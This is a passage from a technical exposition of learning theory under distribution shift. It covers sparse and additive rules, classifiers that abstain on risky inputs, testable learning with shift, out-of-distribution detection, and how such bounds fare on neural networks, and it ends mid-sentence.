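One can assume that the correct label depends on only a few of the input's features, instead of choosing among feature maps. If three measurements out of a thousand determine the label, the other 997 can change in any way without changing the correct label, and they cause errors only if the learned rule uses them. Such theorems tightly restrict the labelling rule but allow almost any inputs in the target.

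### The sparsity theorem

A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n input features. Aaronson and colleagues assume that one k-sparse rule f gives the correct labels in both the source and the target. The learner may return any k-sparse rule h that fits all m source examples. Let d be the VC dimension of the allowed rules once the k features are fixed, and let A be the set of features that f or h uses, of which there are at most 2k. For some constant C, suppose that

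$$m \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d + k\ln n}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h has risk at most ε on every target in which the features in A have the same joint distribution as in the source. The other features can change so much that the source and target have no inputs in common.

The proof first shows that searching for the right features adds little to the VC dimension. There are at most n^k ways to choose k features, and a union of N classes of VC dimension d has VC dimension at most 4d + 10 ln N, so the class of k-sparse rules has VC dimension at most 4d + 10k ln n. By the classical theorem, enough examples then ensure that every rule in the class that fits them has source risk at most ε. Finally, whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. Those features have the same distribution in the source and the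 target, so the target risk of h equals its source risk.

With n = 1,000 yes-or-no features and k = 3, allowing every possible rule on three features gives d = 8. Then k ln n is 20.7, and the leading term (d + k ln n)/ε is 574 for ε = 0.05. This leaves out C and the final logarithm, which is about 6 for δ = 0.05. Because the features are yes-or-no, we can avoid both by counting the rules directly. There are at most 43 billion, and one with a risk above 5% fits m random examples with probability at most exp(−0.05m). About 550 examples therefore make it unlikely that any rule with a risk above 5% fits them all.

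With a million features instead of a thousand, the same calculation gives 964 examples. The number of relevant features, k, matters far more. For k = 10, d is 1,024 and the leading term is about 22,000.

### Which features have to match

A learned rule can fail on the target even when the features in the true rule keep their distribution. Suppose the true rule is x₁, and x₂ is always 0 in the source and always 1 in the target. As in the red-pixel example, x₁ ⊕ x₂ then fits the source perfectly but is wrong on every target input, even if the distribution of x₁ is unchanged. The theorem gives no guarantee here because the learned rule uses x₂, so x₂ belongs to A.

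A learner that tries one-feature rules first would return x₁ and avoid this mistake. But a preference for few features cannot choose between two features that always occur together. In the earlier example with red and blue backgrounds, the shape rule and the colour rule are both 1-sparse, and the colour rule fails in the target even if each colour and each shape is as common as before. The theorem therefore requires the joint distribution to match.

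The learner knows which features h uses but not which ones f uses. With unlabelled target inputs, it could compare source and target on the features of h together with every set of three others. For n = 1,000, that is about 165 million comparisons. It can skip any set of features on which no allowed rule fits the source labels. If the distributions match in all the remaining comparisons, the guarantee applies even though f is unknown. However, the learner cannot tell from unlabelled inputs whether f still gives the correct labels in the target.

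An exact match is unlikely in practice, so a second version of the theorem requires only that the ε-weight ratio, computed on the features in A, is at least r. It replaces ε with rε in the sample size. This gives a much better bound than applying the same condition to all features. When each of 100 independent normal features shifted by half a standard deviation, the ratio at ε = 0.05 was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. On the six features that two 3-sparse rules can use, it is 0.041, so the leading term grows by a factor of about 24 instead of several billion.

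### Rules that use a few weighted sums

Rotating the coordinates can turn a rule that uses three features into one that uses all thousand. Aaronson and colleagues therefore also consider what they call subspace juntas, rules of the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows. Such a rule depends on the input only through k weighted sums of its features. The same proof works if the source and target match on the subspace spanned by the sums that f and h use.

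Searching for weighted sums takes much more data, because there are infinitely many candidates. The VC dimension can be infinite even if g is a single fixed function. In one example, g is a square wave that alternates between 0 and 1, and a suitable choice of weights can produce any pattern of labels on the points 2, 4, 8 and so on. If g instead combines t polynomial thresholds of degree at most l, the VC dimension is at most

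$$2\left(kn + t\binom{k+l}{l}\right)\log_2\big(12t(l+1)\big)$$

This grows in proportion to n instead of ln n. No better dependence on n is possible in general, because linear classifiers through the origin use only one weighted sum and already have VC dimension n. With 1,000 features and ε = 0.05, the leading term is 20,000 for these classifiers and about 180 for a cut-off on one of the original features.

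Small errors in the weights also matter more under shift. Suppose the true rule is the sign of x₁ and the learner returns the sign of x₁ + 0.01x₂. The two rules almost always agree in the source if both features have standard deviation 1 there, but if x₂ is around 1,000 in the target, the learned rule nearly always predicts a positive label. The guarantee does not cover that target, because the learned rule depends slightly on x₂. A sparse learner can set the weight of x₂ to exactly zero.

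### Labels that no sparse rule fits

Real labels rarely follow a sparse rule exactly. For arbitrary labels, let opt be the lowest source risk of any rule in the class, and let h minimise the error on the source sample. If the features used by h and by the best joint predictor match, then

$$R_T(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{opt} + \lambda + \varepsilon$$

where λ is the joint error. With an ε-weight ratio of at least r, the first two terms become (opt + λ)/r. The proof is nearly the same as for the discrepancy bound, but the divergence disappears because the two rules disagree equally often in both places. The number of examples is now proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and λ still depends on target labels.

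Aaronson and colleagues studied sparsity by using 2024 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained logistic regression on California and tested it on Texas, using 711 columns, many of them irrelevant. They varied a penalty on the size of the coefficients to control how many were zero. Their scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

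| Columns used (average of five runs) | California, held-out data | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in California barely changed beyond about 100 columns, while accuracy in Texas fell by almost ten points, so testing on held-out source data would not have revealed the problem. But the number of columns cannot be the whole explanation, because the model lost 5.6 points in Texas between the last two rows after gaining only 30 columns. The penalty was also 200 times weaker in the last row, so larger coefficients may have caused much of the drop.

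The experiment does not test the theorem's matching condition either, because Aaronson and colleagues compared each column's distribution separately, not the joint distribution, and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses. They describe the result as an association between sparsity and performance in Texas.

The bound would be of little use for this model even if the condition held. If no rule with 102 columns does better than the one in the table, and we treat balanced error as the error rate, then opt is 0.125 and λ is 0.125 + 0.132 = 0.257. With about 65,000 training examples and a constant of 1, ε is about 0.11. The bound is then 0.49, compared with an error of 0.13 in Texas and 0.50 for guessing.

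### Who chooses the features

Goodman's objection that simplicity depends on the vocabulary also applies to sparsity. In the example with x₁ and x₂, suppose the data contain u = x₁ ⊕ x₂ instead of x₁. The false rule then uses only u, while the true rule becomes u ⊕ x₂, which uses two features. Allowing weighted sums makes the theorem independent of rotations, but not of nonlinear recodings like this one.

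Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the features need a source, and they assume that a learner perceives the world through distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels. This assumption is plausible for a table of medical measurements but harder to apply to photos, where "is a dog" depends on thousands of pixels. Another network could compute such a feature, but its output might change when an irrelevant pixel does, and then the theorem's assumption fails before the sparse rule is applied.

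The theorem also gives no method for finding a sparse rule. A computer can search the 166 million ways to choose three features out of a thousand, but not the roughly 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten. Aaronson and colleagues leave efficient algorithms for finding the relevant subspace to future work. Ordinary training might favour simple rules without an explicit search, and some evidence from small models supports this. *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) describes a 2023 result by Abbe and colleagues about yes-or-no inputs coded as 1 and −1. When part of the input space is missing from training, gradient descent on one simple type of model favours the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data.

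In this coding, x₁ ⊕ x₂ is the product x₁x₂, up to sign. The product has degree 2 and x₁ has degree 1, so the preference for low degree gives the right answer in the example above. But it gives the wrong answer if the product is the true rule and x₂ never varies in training. A low-degree rule also need not be sparse. The average of a thousand features has degree 1 but uses all of them, so these results do not establish that a large image classifier learns a sparse rule.

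### Unseen combinations of familiar features

Other restrictions allow every feature to matter but limit how features combine. Suppose a hospital predicts the length of a stay from a patient's age group and treatment. On average, adults stay 2 days with the standard treatment and 4 with a new one, and children stay 3 days with the standard treatment. No child has had the new treatment. If a rule can combine the two features in any way, it could predict any number of days for a child given the new treatment.

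If the effects of age and treatment add up, the answer is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 days. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study such additive rules, f(x) = Σfᵢ(xᵢ), where each fᵢ can be any function of its own feature. They measure the worst possible increase in squared error by

$$\tau = \sup_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_T[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}_S[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}$$

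where f and g are both additive. If g is the true rule, the target error of f is at most τ times its source error.

For two features with finitely many values, τ is finite if every value that occurs in the target also occurs in the source and the source combinations are connected. For age and treatment, we can picture a line between each age group and each treatment that occur together in the source. The combinations are connected if we can follow these lines from any age group or treatment to any other. If adults had only the standard treatment and children only the new one, the combinations would not be connected, and the data could not separate the effect of age from that of treatment.

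In the hospital example, the source combinations are connected. Suppose they are equally common and the target consists only of children with the new treatment. The target error is the sum of two source errors minus the third, so τ is exactly 9. A typical error of 0.1 days in the source can therefore grow to at most 0.3 days in the target. The general bound from Dong and Ma gives τ ≤ 12, which is only slightly looser than the exact value.

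If each pair of d features follows a normal distribution and each feature's own distribution stays the same, τ is provably at most d divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. For ten features, this bound is 10 if they are independent and 100 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The result could apply to a weather model trained on the west coast of the United States and used on the east coast. Temperature and rainfall have similar ranges on both coasts, but the rainy season coincides with the winter cold only in the west.

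The bound weakens quickly if the true rule is only approximately additive. With τ = 9, the target error can be as high as 36 times the model's source error plus 76 times the error of the best additive approximation, averaged over source and target. Additivity also does not help with the pixel that was always red in training, because the source has no examples of that pixel being yellow.

If the effects multiply instead, the average for children with the new treatment is 3 × 4/2 = 6 days rather than 5, although both rules fit the three known averages exactly. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, study a general version in which the expected label is the inner product of two vectors, one for each feature. Predicting labels for the unseen combinations then amounts to filling in the missing block of a low-rank table, in which each entry is the sum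 of a few products of a row value and a column value.

The data must include a block of combinations in which all the relevant factors already appear. Even then, the estimate is unstable if one of those factors is weak. If adults with the standard treatment stayed an average of 0.2 days instead of 2, the prediction would be 60 days, and an error of 0.1 days in that average could change it to 40 or 120 days. Earlier theorems therefore required a table of exactly low rank or a sharp drop between strong and weak factors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a two-stage training method can succeed when the factors' strength declines gradually, as it tends to in real data. They guarantee that the target error in excess of label noise shrinks to zero as the data grow.

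### Polynomial and smooth rules

Restricting the rule to polynomials also makes extrapolation possible. Let M be the largest ratio of source density to target density, the inverse of the usual density ratio. For polynomials of degree D and a target such as a normal distribution, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the squared error in the target is at most C_D·M^(2D) times that in the source, where C_D depends only on the degree. If the source is the target with half of its probability cut off, the usual ratio is infinite but M is only 2. Even with this shift held fixed, the bound weakens as the degree rises, since M^(2D) is 4 for straight lines, 64 for cubics and about a million for degree 10.

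One illustration compares a polynomial of degree 20 with a neural network, both trained on a smooth wave pattern inside a rectangle. Outside the rectangle, the polynomial followed the pattern for some distance, while the network failed completely. For yes-or-no inputs, even a polynomial of degree 1 can fail if one feature never varies in the source. Requiring that no single feature has much influence on the error restores a guarantee.

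A weaker restriction is that the label changes gradually. If the true function and the predictor agree at a training point and each changes by at most L per unit of distance, they differ by at most 2Lt at distance t. Some limit on the rate of change is necessary. According to *Engression* (2023), even increasing functions that agree within the training range can differ by any amount outside it if the noise is added to the function's output. If the noise is added to the input instead, extrapolation becomes possible. Suppose patients receive doses of up to 10 units but absorb randomly more or less than they are given. Some of their responses show the effect of doses above 10. A method can use this information if it models the whole distribution of responses, not just the average.

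Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, derive bounds that depend on distance without assuming that the data are random. They consider a learner that fits its training points exactly, using the function with the smallest norm, which in many cases means the smoothest one. Call this function f_in, and let f_all be the corresponding function for the training and new points together. In the usual spaces with an inner product, the average squared error on the new points is at most

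$$D^2\big(\|f_{\text{all}}\|^2 - \|f_{\text{in}}\|^2\big)$$

D is the largest root-mean-square value that a function can have on the new points if it has norm 1 and is zero at every training point. For a single new point, D is the distance from that point's representation to the span of the training points' representations.

The norm of f_all depends on the new labels. Without them, the learner has to assume a limit on the norm of the true function, whose norm is at least as large as that of f_all. For example, suppose the similarity of two inputs at distance t is exp(−t), the only training point has label 0.6, and the true function has norm at most 1. The error is then at most 0.34 at distance 0.1 from the training point, 0.74 at distance 1 and 0.80 at distance 3. Raginsky and Recht show that the bound is essentially the best possible, so most of the looseness at large distances is unavoidable.

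They add probability only afterwards. If training and new points are independent draws from one distribution, averaging the bound recovers a standard rate proportional to 1/n. They also prove a bound for classifiers that separate the two classes by the widest possible margin. When each point in turn is left out of training, the average loss on the left-out points is at most R²‖f‖²/n, where R is the largest length of an input. With R = 1, ‖f‖ = 10 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 1%. It does not assume random sampling, but it concerns points within one dataset, so it does not bound the error at another hospital.

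For other learners, assumptions about how the loss curves near its minimum replace exact fitting. The resulting bound compares the slopes of the source and target losses at the best target predictor, so computing it also requires target labels.

Distance is also less informative when there are many features. Suppose inputs have a million features and are spread evenly in all directions, and the learner fits a linear function to 10,000 training examples. For a new input from the same distribution, D² is already about 99% of its largest possible value. A shift can hardly increase D², so the guarantee depends almost entirely on the assumed limit on the norm.

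## Guarantees from learners that may refuse

Every bound so far applies to a learner that must label all target inputs. A learner that may refuse to answer doesn't need a limit on how far the target inputs lie from the source inputs. It can look at unlabelled target data, refuse to label the inputs that seem risky, and guarantee a low error on the rest. The uncertainty set may then include every possible input distribution, but the learner may have to refuse often. At a hospital, a radiologist would read the X-rays that the learner refuses to label.

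### Refusing single inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for arbitrary source and target inputs. They assume that one rule from a class of VC dimension V gives the correct labels in both places. The learner receives m labelled source examples and m unlabelled target inputs. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which it refuses to answer. With probability at least 1 − δ,

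$$\mathrm{err}_T \le 2\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{rej}_S \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8V\ln(2m)}{m}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{m}$$

Here err_T is the probability that a target input gets a wrong answer, and rej_S is the probability that the learner refuses a source input. Refusals do not count as errors.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h in the ordinary way. It then searches the class for another predictor that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the target sample. If it finds one, it refuses every input where the two disagree and searches again among the remaining inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

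When the search ends, h errs on at most a fraction ε of the target sample. If it erred on more, the true rule would be a predictor that fits the source but disagrees with h too often, and the search would have continued. The algorithm never refuses a source example from the training data, so it rarely refuses new source inputs.

For example, suppose a blood test is normal if the reading lies in some unknown interval. Intervals have VC dimension 2, so with 100,000 readings from each hospital and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.045. The normal readings in the source run from 40 to 60, and the abnormal ones are all at most 35 or at least 70. The classifier h predicts "normal" from 40 to 60. In the target, 1% of readings lie between 35 and 40 and 12% between 60 and 70. An interval from just above 35 to just below 70 also fits the source, and it disagrees with h on 13% of the target. This is more than ε, so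 the learner refuses to classify readings in either gap, and it makes no errors on the other 87%. If only 3% of target readings lay in the gaps, it would classify every reading and err on at most 3% of the sample.

For new patients, the theorem guarantees a target error of at most 8.9% and a refusal rate of at most 4.5% on source patients. A richer class needs far more data for similar guarantees. With the same sample sizes, the limits for a linear classifier on 100 measurements are 63% and 31%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, the sum of the two rates cannot shrink faster than √(V/m), even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs, compared with roughly V/m for ordinary learning without shift.

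### How often the learner refuses in the target

The theorem limits refusals in the source, but a hospital cares about refusals in the target. No general limit on target refusals is possible, because the target may consist entirely of inputs that the source data give no information about. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that target refusals exceed source refusals by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the target density is at most Λ times the source density on some set of inputs, target refusals in that set are at most Λ times the source refusals.

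These are the formulas that earlier turned a source risk into a worst-case target risk. In the example with ward patients, emergency patients and children, the total variation distance was 0.4, the density ratio was at most 4 on familiar inputs, and 10% of the target was unseen. A learner that refuses 4.5% of source inputs could refuse up to 44.5% of the target by the first formula and up to 28% by the second. The shift now raises the limit on refusals instead of loosening the error bound. This helps because the hospital can count refusals without labels, which it would need to count errors.

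A rich class is still a problem when the learner may refuse. In the red-pixel example, if the class contains both x and x ⊕ y, the learner refuses all the yellow-pixel photos because the two rules disagree on them. This avoids labelling cats as dogs, but the option to refuse gives the learner no new basis for preferring the sensible rule.

### Adversaries, noise and computing time

Unlabelled target data matter most when an adversary chooses the inputs. A spammer who finds one image that a classifier gets wrong can send thousands of near-copies. A learner that fixes its refusal rule before seeing these messages cannot detect the cluster. Rejectron can, because it uses the unlabelled messages to choose what to refuse. A version of its guarantee holds even if the spammer knows the classifier and the algorithm.

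Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, a simulated adversary took one misclassified image and made 3,000 copies, each with a barely visible change to one pixel. These copies made up half of the target set. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from source data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 77% on this set. When capital letters replaced the copies, its error rate was 0.8%. A simplified version of the new method, which refuses images that a second classifier classifies as coming from the target, had a low error rate and refused few source images at a suitable threshold, but choosing that threshold from measured errors would require target labels.

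Noisy labels weaken the guarantee considerably. Suppose the best single rule for source and target errs on at most a fraction η of examples in each. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can then guarantee that its error rate on the target and its refusal rate on the source are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%.

Refusals may also fall mostly on one group. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of classifiers that infer gender from photos and are much less accurate for people with darker skin, probably because of unrepresentative training data. Refusing to classify most of these people would reduce errors but could harm them in another way, so Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using the method there and recommend collecting more diverse data.

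Rejectron can also be very slow, even for simple classes, because it has to find the predictor with the fewest errors on arbitrarily labelled data. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replace this step with an easier one. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, divides the inputs by their predicted label. Within each part, it trains classifiers to flag target inputs but almost no source inputs, and it refuses whatever they flag.

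A small example shows why inputs should be divided by predicted label. The class consists of lines through the origin. The source contains only the points u and −u, and the target also contains v and −v. The source labels do not determine the label of v, so the learner should refuse v and −v. No line through the origin can flag both, because they lie on opposite sides of it. Each group of inputs with the same predicted label contains only one point from each pair, and a line can separate those two.

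Kalai and Kanade prove that learning with refusals under arbitrary shift is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as "reliable" learning, in which the learner must avoid almost all false positives, or almost all false negatives. Conjunctions, which are rules such as "pneumonia if there is fever and cough and an opacity", are easy to learn in the ordinary setting. But an efficient method for learning them with refusals in this setting of arbitrary shift would also solve a long-standing open problem about learning "or" combinations of such rules.

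### Accepting or rejecting the whole target sample

A learner can also make a single decision about the entire target. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, call this testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, then either rejects or accepts and returns a classifier. Its guarantee has two parts:

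- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, the classifier's target risk is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

This version of soundness assumes that a single rule in the class fits both the training and test distributions perfectly, so λ = 0. Without the completeness requirement, a learner could satisfy soundness by always rejecting.

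Klivans and colleagues compare the moments of the two input distributions, because testing whether the distributions are the same requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features, even in simple cases. Moments are the averages of features and their products, such as x₁, x₁x₂ or x₁³. The learner rejects if any moment up to a chosen order differs too much between source and target. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the source labels and predicts the polynomial's sign.

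Moments suffice because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, and its average depends only on moments. Two polynomials that are close on the source are therefore close on any target with the same moments. The true rule is usually not a polynomial, so the proof requires one polynomial that is never above it and another that is never below it, with a small average squared gap between them on the source. When the moments match, the gap is also small on the target, so both polynomials are close to the true rule there.

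A simplified version of the argument works for a single feature with a standard normal distribution in the source. Suppose the label is 1 only when x exceeds 3. A few hundred source examples will probably all have the label 0, so the learner predicts 0 everywhere and is wrong on any target input above 3. The label is never greater than x²/9, so if the average of x² is 1 in the target, as in the source, at most 11% of target inputs can exceed 3. Matching the average of x⁴ lowers this limit to 3.7%, and matching x⁶ lowers it to 2.1%. These limits hold for every target distribution with those moments.

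With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments to check up to order 4 and 1.7 billion up to order 6, so the running time depends on the order that the class requires. Klivans and colleagues work this out for halfspaces (linear classifiers) when the source inputs have a standard normal distribution with d features.

| Class and labels | Running time |
|---|---|
| Boundary through the origin, any labels | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
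| Any boundary, λ = 0 | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Any boundary, any labels | d^Õ(1/ε²) |

The symbol Õ hides logarithmic factors. If we ignore constants, the exponent at ε = 0.1 is about 2.3 in the second row and 100 in the third.

The faster algorithm in the second row treats two cases separately. If both labels are reasonably common in the source, it estimates the boundary very precisely and checks that few target inputs fall where the remaining candidates disagree. If nearly all labels are the same, the direction of the boundary is unknown, so the algorithm uses moments to check that few target inputs lie far out in any direction, as in the example with x above 3.

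Some classes require too many examples to learn in practice. Klivans and colleagues prove that when d is large, a learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples for rules that label the inside of a convex set 1 and the outside 0, even with λ = 0. With d = 1,000 features, that is about a trillion examples.

### Rejecting harmless shifts

Completeness requires the learner to accept in only one case, when the two input distributions are identical. A learner that rejects every other target satisfies the definition, even if its classifier would have made no errors on those targets. In the earlier example, multiplying every input by 10 did not change the error of linear classifiers through the origin. The moment test would reject that target, because the average of each squared feature rises from 1 to 100. It would also reject a target in which only an irrelevant feature had shifted.

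For halfspaces through the origin, Klivans and colleagues note that the learner can accept a much wider set of targets, the isotropic log-concave distributions. These have mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and a density whose logarithm is concave. They include the normal distribution and suitably scaled uniform distributions on convex sets. The inputs multiplied by 10 still fail, because their variance is 100.

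A tolerant learner must accept every target within some distance θ of the source. Goel and colleagues (2024) developed such algorithms in *Tolerant algorithms for learning with arbitrary covariate shift*. Rejectron also yields a tolerant learner, though not necessarily a fast one. The learner runs Rejectron, accepts the target if Rejectron refuses at most a share ε + θ of the inputs, and guesses on the refused inputs. Apart from sampling error, it accepts every target within total variation distance θ of the source, and its error on accepted targets is at most 3ε + θ. With ε = 0.01 and θ = 0.05, this bound is 8%.

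The θ in that bound is mostly unavoidable. Suppose a share θ of the target lies at one point far from all source inputs. Two linear rules fit the source data, but one labels the point 0 and the other labels it 1. A learner that must accept this target has an error of at least θ/2 under one of the two rules. Tolerance therefore loosens the bound, though it also means the learner rejects fewer harmless targets.

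### Shift multiaccuracy

When no rule fits the labels perfectly, the soundness guarantee has to include the joint error λ. The general moment-matching theorem of Klivans and colleagues guarantees a target risk of at most 32λ + ε, which is vacuous once λ exceeds about 3%. Later work improved this to λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest source risk in the class, and Stavropoulos shows how to remove opt.

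The term enters the classical bound through the source risk of h, which is at least opt if h belongs to the class. Stavropoulos replaces the source risk with another training criterion. With R_T(h, f) again denoting how often h and f disagree in the target, the shift multiaccuracy error of h is

$$\mathrm{SMA}(h) = \sup_{f \in H}\big[R_T(h,f) - R_S(f)\big]$$

If it is small, h disagrees with each f in the target hardly more often than f errs in the source. So h has to stay close to predictors that do well on the source, but it may differ from the others. The learner can estimate this quantity without target labels. Replacing R_T(h, f) with R_S(h, f) gives the ordinary multiaccuracy error MA(h), which uses only source data. Stavropoulos proves two inequalities:

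$$\mathrm{SMA}(h) \le \mathrm{MA}(h) + \mathrm{disc}_h(S,T), \qquad R_T(h) \le \mathrm{SMA}(h) + \lambda$$

The inequality on the left holds because moving the disagreement between h and f from the source to the target adds at most disc_h, the discrepancy tied to h. For the one on the right, let h* be the predictor that attains λ. As in the proof of the classical bound, R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_T(h, h*). By definition, R_T(h, h*) is at most R_S(h*) + SMA(h), and the two risks of h* add up to λ. Together, the inequalities give

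$$R_T(h) \le \mathrm{MA}(h) + \mathrm{disc}_h(S,T) + \lambda$$

This bound has the same form as the classical one, with MA(h) in place of the source risk. The change helps because training can make MA(h) almost zero even when every predictor in the class has a high source risk, though the predictor that achieves this may have to be randomised.

In the earlier example with opacity scores, λ is 0.35. The best cut-off, 5, has a shift multiaccuracy error of 0.15, so its bound stays at 0.50. The learner could instead use the cut-off 3 with probability 3/7 and the cut-off 5 otherwise.

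| Predictor | Source risk | SMA | Bound | True target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Random choice between 3 and 5 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.179 |

The random choice has a higher source risk but a smaller upper bound on target risk. Cut-off 5 disagrees too often with cut-offs such as 3, which also do fairly well on the source and might be better in the target. Randomising limits the error whichever cut-off is right. In this case the target risk is lower too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Randomising can also give two identical X-rays different labels, but standard techniques can remove the randomness if no single input is too common in the source.

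Stavropoulos also proves that SMA(h) equals the largest possible value of R_T(h) − λ over all ways of labelling the target inputs. If a bound of the form R_T(h) ≤ λ + c holds for every labelling, c must therefore be at least SMA(h), so the remaining looseness comes from not knowing the labels.

The learner's lack of target labels also explains why λ stays in the bound. Suppose the target inputs have exactly the source distribution but every label is reversed. The learner receives the same data as it would without any shift, so completeness requires it to accept. A classifier with no source errors then has a target risk of 1. Its shift multiaccuracy error is 0, and only λ, which is 1, reflects the reversal. Klivans and colleagues use this construction to prove that every TDS learner's error guarantee must grow in proportion to λ.

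### The cost of the stronger guarantee

Stavropoulos proposes a new definition of TDS learning, in which the learner may accept only if SMA(h) is at most ε. The new definition keeps the same completeness condition, improves the guarantee to λ + ε, and connects TDS learning to ordinary learning with noisy labels. When the target is identical to the source, λ is 2·opt, so the older definition guaranteed only 3·opt + ε. If the best rule errs on 5% of examples, that guarantee is 15% plus ε, while an ordinary learner gets close to 5%. Under the new definition, the learner's output is multiaccurate when there is no shift, and a recent theorem converts any method for finding multiaccurate predictors into a learner with a risk of opt plus a term of order √ε.

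Known lower bounds for ordinary learning therefore carry over. With noisy labels and normally distributed inputs, learning a halfspace to within ε of opt takes time d^Ω(1/ε²). Since the conversion turns ε into roughly √ε, TDS learning of halfspaces under the new definition takes time at least d^Ω(1/ε), while the best known algorithms take d^Õ(1/ε²). The previous lower bound had an exponent of only about log(1/ε). The new bound applies to statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. These include gradient descent and moment matching, but other kinds of algorithms could conceivably be faster.

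Stavropoulos also determines, up to polynomial factors, how many examples the new definition requires. The number depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class on m source inputs. If this complexity is at most ε, a number of examples proportional to m times a power of 1/ε is enough. If it is above a constant times ε, every learner needs at least on the order of √m examples. Convex sets are a hard case in high dimensions. Almost all normally distributed points there lie on the outside of the cloud they form, so a convex set can include any chosen subset and leave out the rest. The class can therefore fit random labels on exponentially many points, which keeps its Rademacher complexity high. The lower bound holds even if the training labels contain no noise.

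The fast algorithms restrict the source instead of the target. They assume the source inputs follow a known type of distribution, such as a normal distribution or random yes-or-no features, and that the class is simple, such as halfspaces or small decision trees. Klivans and colleagues explain that, for halfspaces through the origin, a further test can check the assumption about the source. X-ray pixels do not follow any of these distributions, and a large neural network is not a simple class, so researchers instead estimate disagreement bounds for such networks by further training. Even where the algorithms apply, a hospital that accepts a classifier must still trust that some rule in the class fits the labels in both the source and the target.

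### Detecting inputs from outside the source

All these learners examine unlabelled target inputs before deciding what to refuse. A hospital may need to recognise an unfamiliar X-ray as soon as it arrives, with a detector trained only on source data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies when this is possible. New inputs come from a mixture of the source and an unknown outside distribution, and the detector must determine which of the two produced each input.

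If the two distributions can produce the same input, no detector can always be right. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can be impossible even if the distributions never overlap. A finite sample is compatible with infinitely many source distributions, and an outside distribution may occupy any gap between the sample points. Collecting more data does not solve this, even if the learner may decide when it has enough.

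Detection is possible if every outside input is more than a known distance τ from every input the source can produce. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts an outside input, and it flags fewer source inputs as the training sample grows. For instance, suppose a detector is trained on the adults in CheXpert and accepts any patient whose age is within five years of a training patient's. It would flag all the children in Pedi-CXR.

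Garov and Chaudhuri show that the learner can know in advance how many examples it needs if the source inputs also lie in a region of limited size. But the number may be enormous. A simple way to guarantee coverage is to divide the region into cells no more than τ across and collect examples from all the cells that matter. If each input consists of 20 measurements between 0 and 1, and τ = 0.5, this takes about 10¹⁹ cells.

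Other assumptions can replace the distance. Detection is possible if the two distributions do not overlap and the density of either one changes gradually, at a known rate. With two or more features, assuming that the source fills a convex region is not enough by itself. If the source also has a density, so that no single point or boundary carries positive probability, a detector can learn the region, but no fixed number of examples is enough for all such sources. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and common benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind, but they leave open which ones.

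## What the bounds are worth on neural networks

Researchers have rarely computed these bounds for actual networks. Breitholtz and Fredrik Johansson reviewed 25 bounds for learners with labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and none of the original papers had computed its bound in full. By their count, 22 of the 25 contain a term that the learner cannot estimate, usually a version of λ. They also list 16 as intractable for neural networks, often because of a supremum over all predictors. Only two bounds avoid both problems.

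### Four bounds on two favourable tasks

Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds on two tasks that satisfy covariate shift and overlap by design. In the first task, networks had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images from MNIST and MNIST-M, which blends MNIST digits with patches of photographs. The source contains 11/12 of the zeros from MNIST and 1/12 of those from MNIST-M. With each following digit, the MNIST fraction falls by 1/12 and the MNIST-M fraction rises by 1/12. The target contains the remaining images, so a zero from MNIST-M is 11 times as common in the target as in the source.

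In the second task, the source is CheXpert plus a random fifth of the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection. The target is the rest of ChestX-ray14, and the networks predict whether an X-ray is labeled "no finding". The largest density ratio M is again about 11.

All four are PAC-Bayes bounds, so they limit the average risk of a network drawn at random from the posterior. The simplest one uses importance weights. For any γ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

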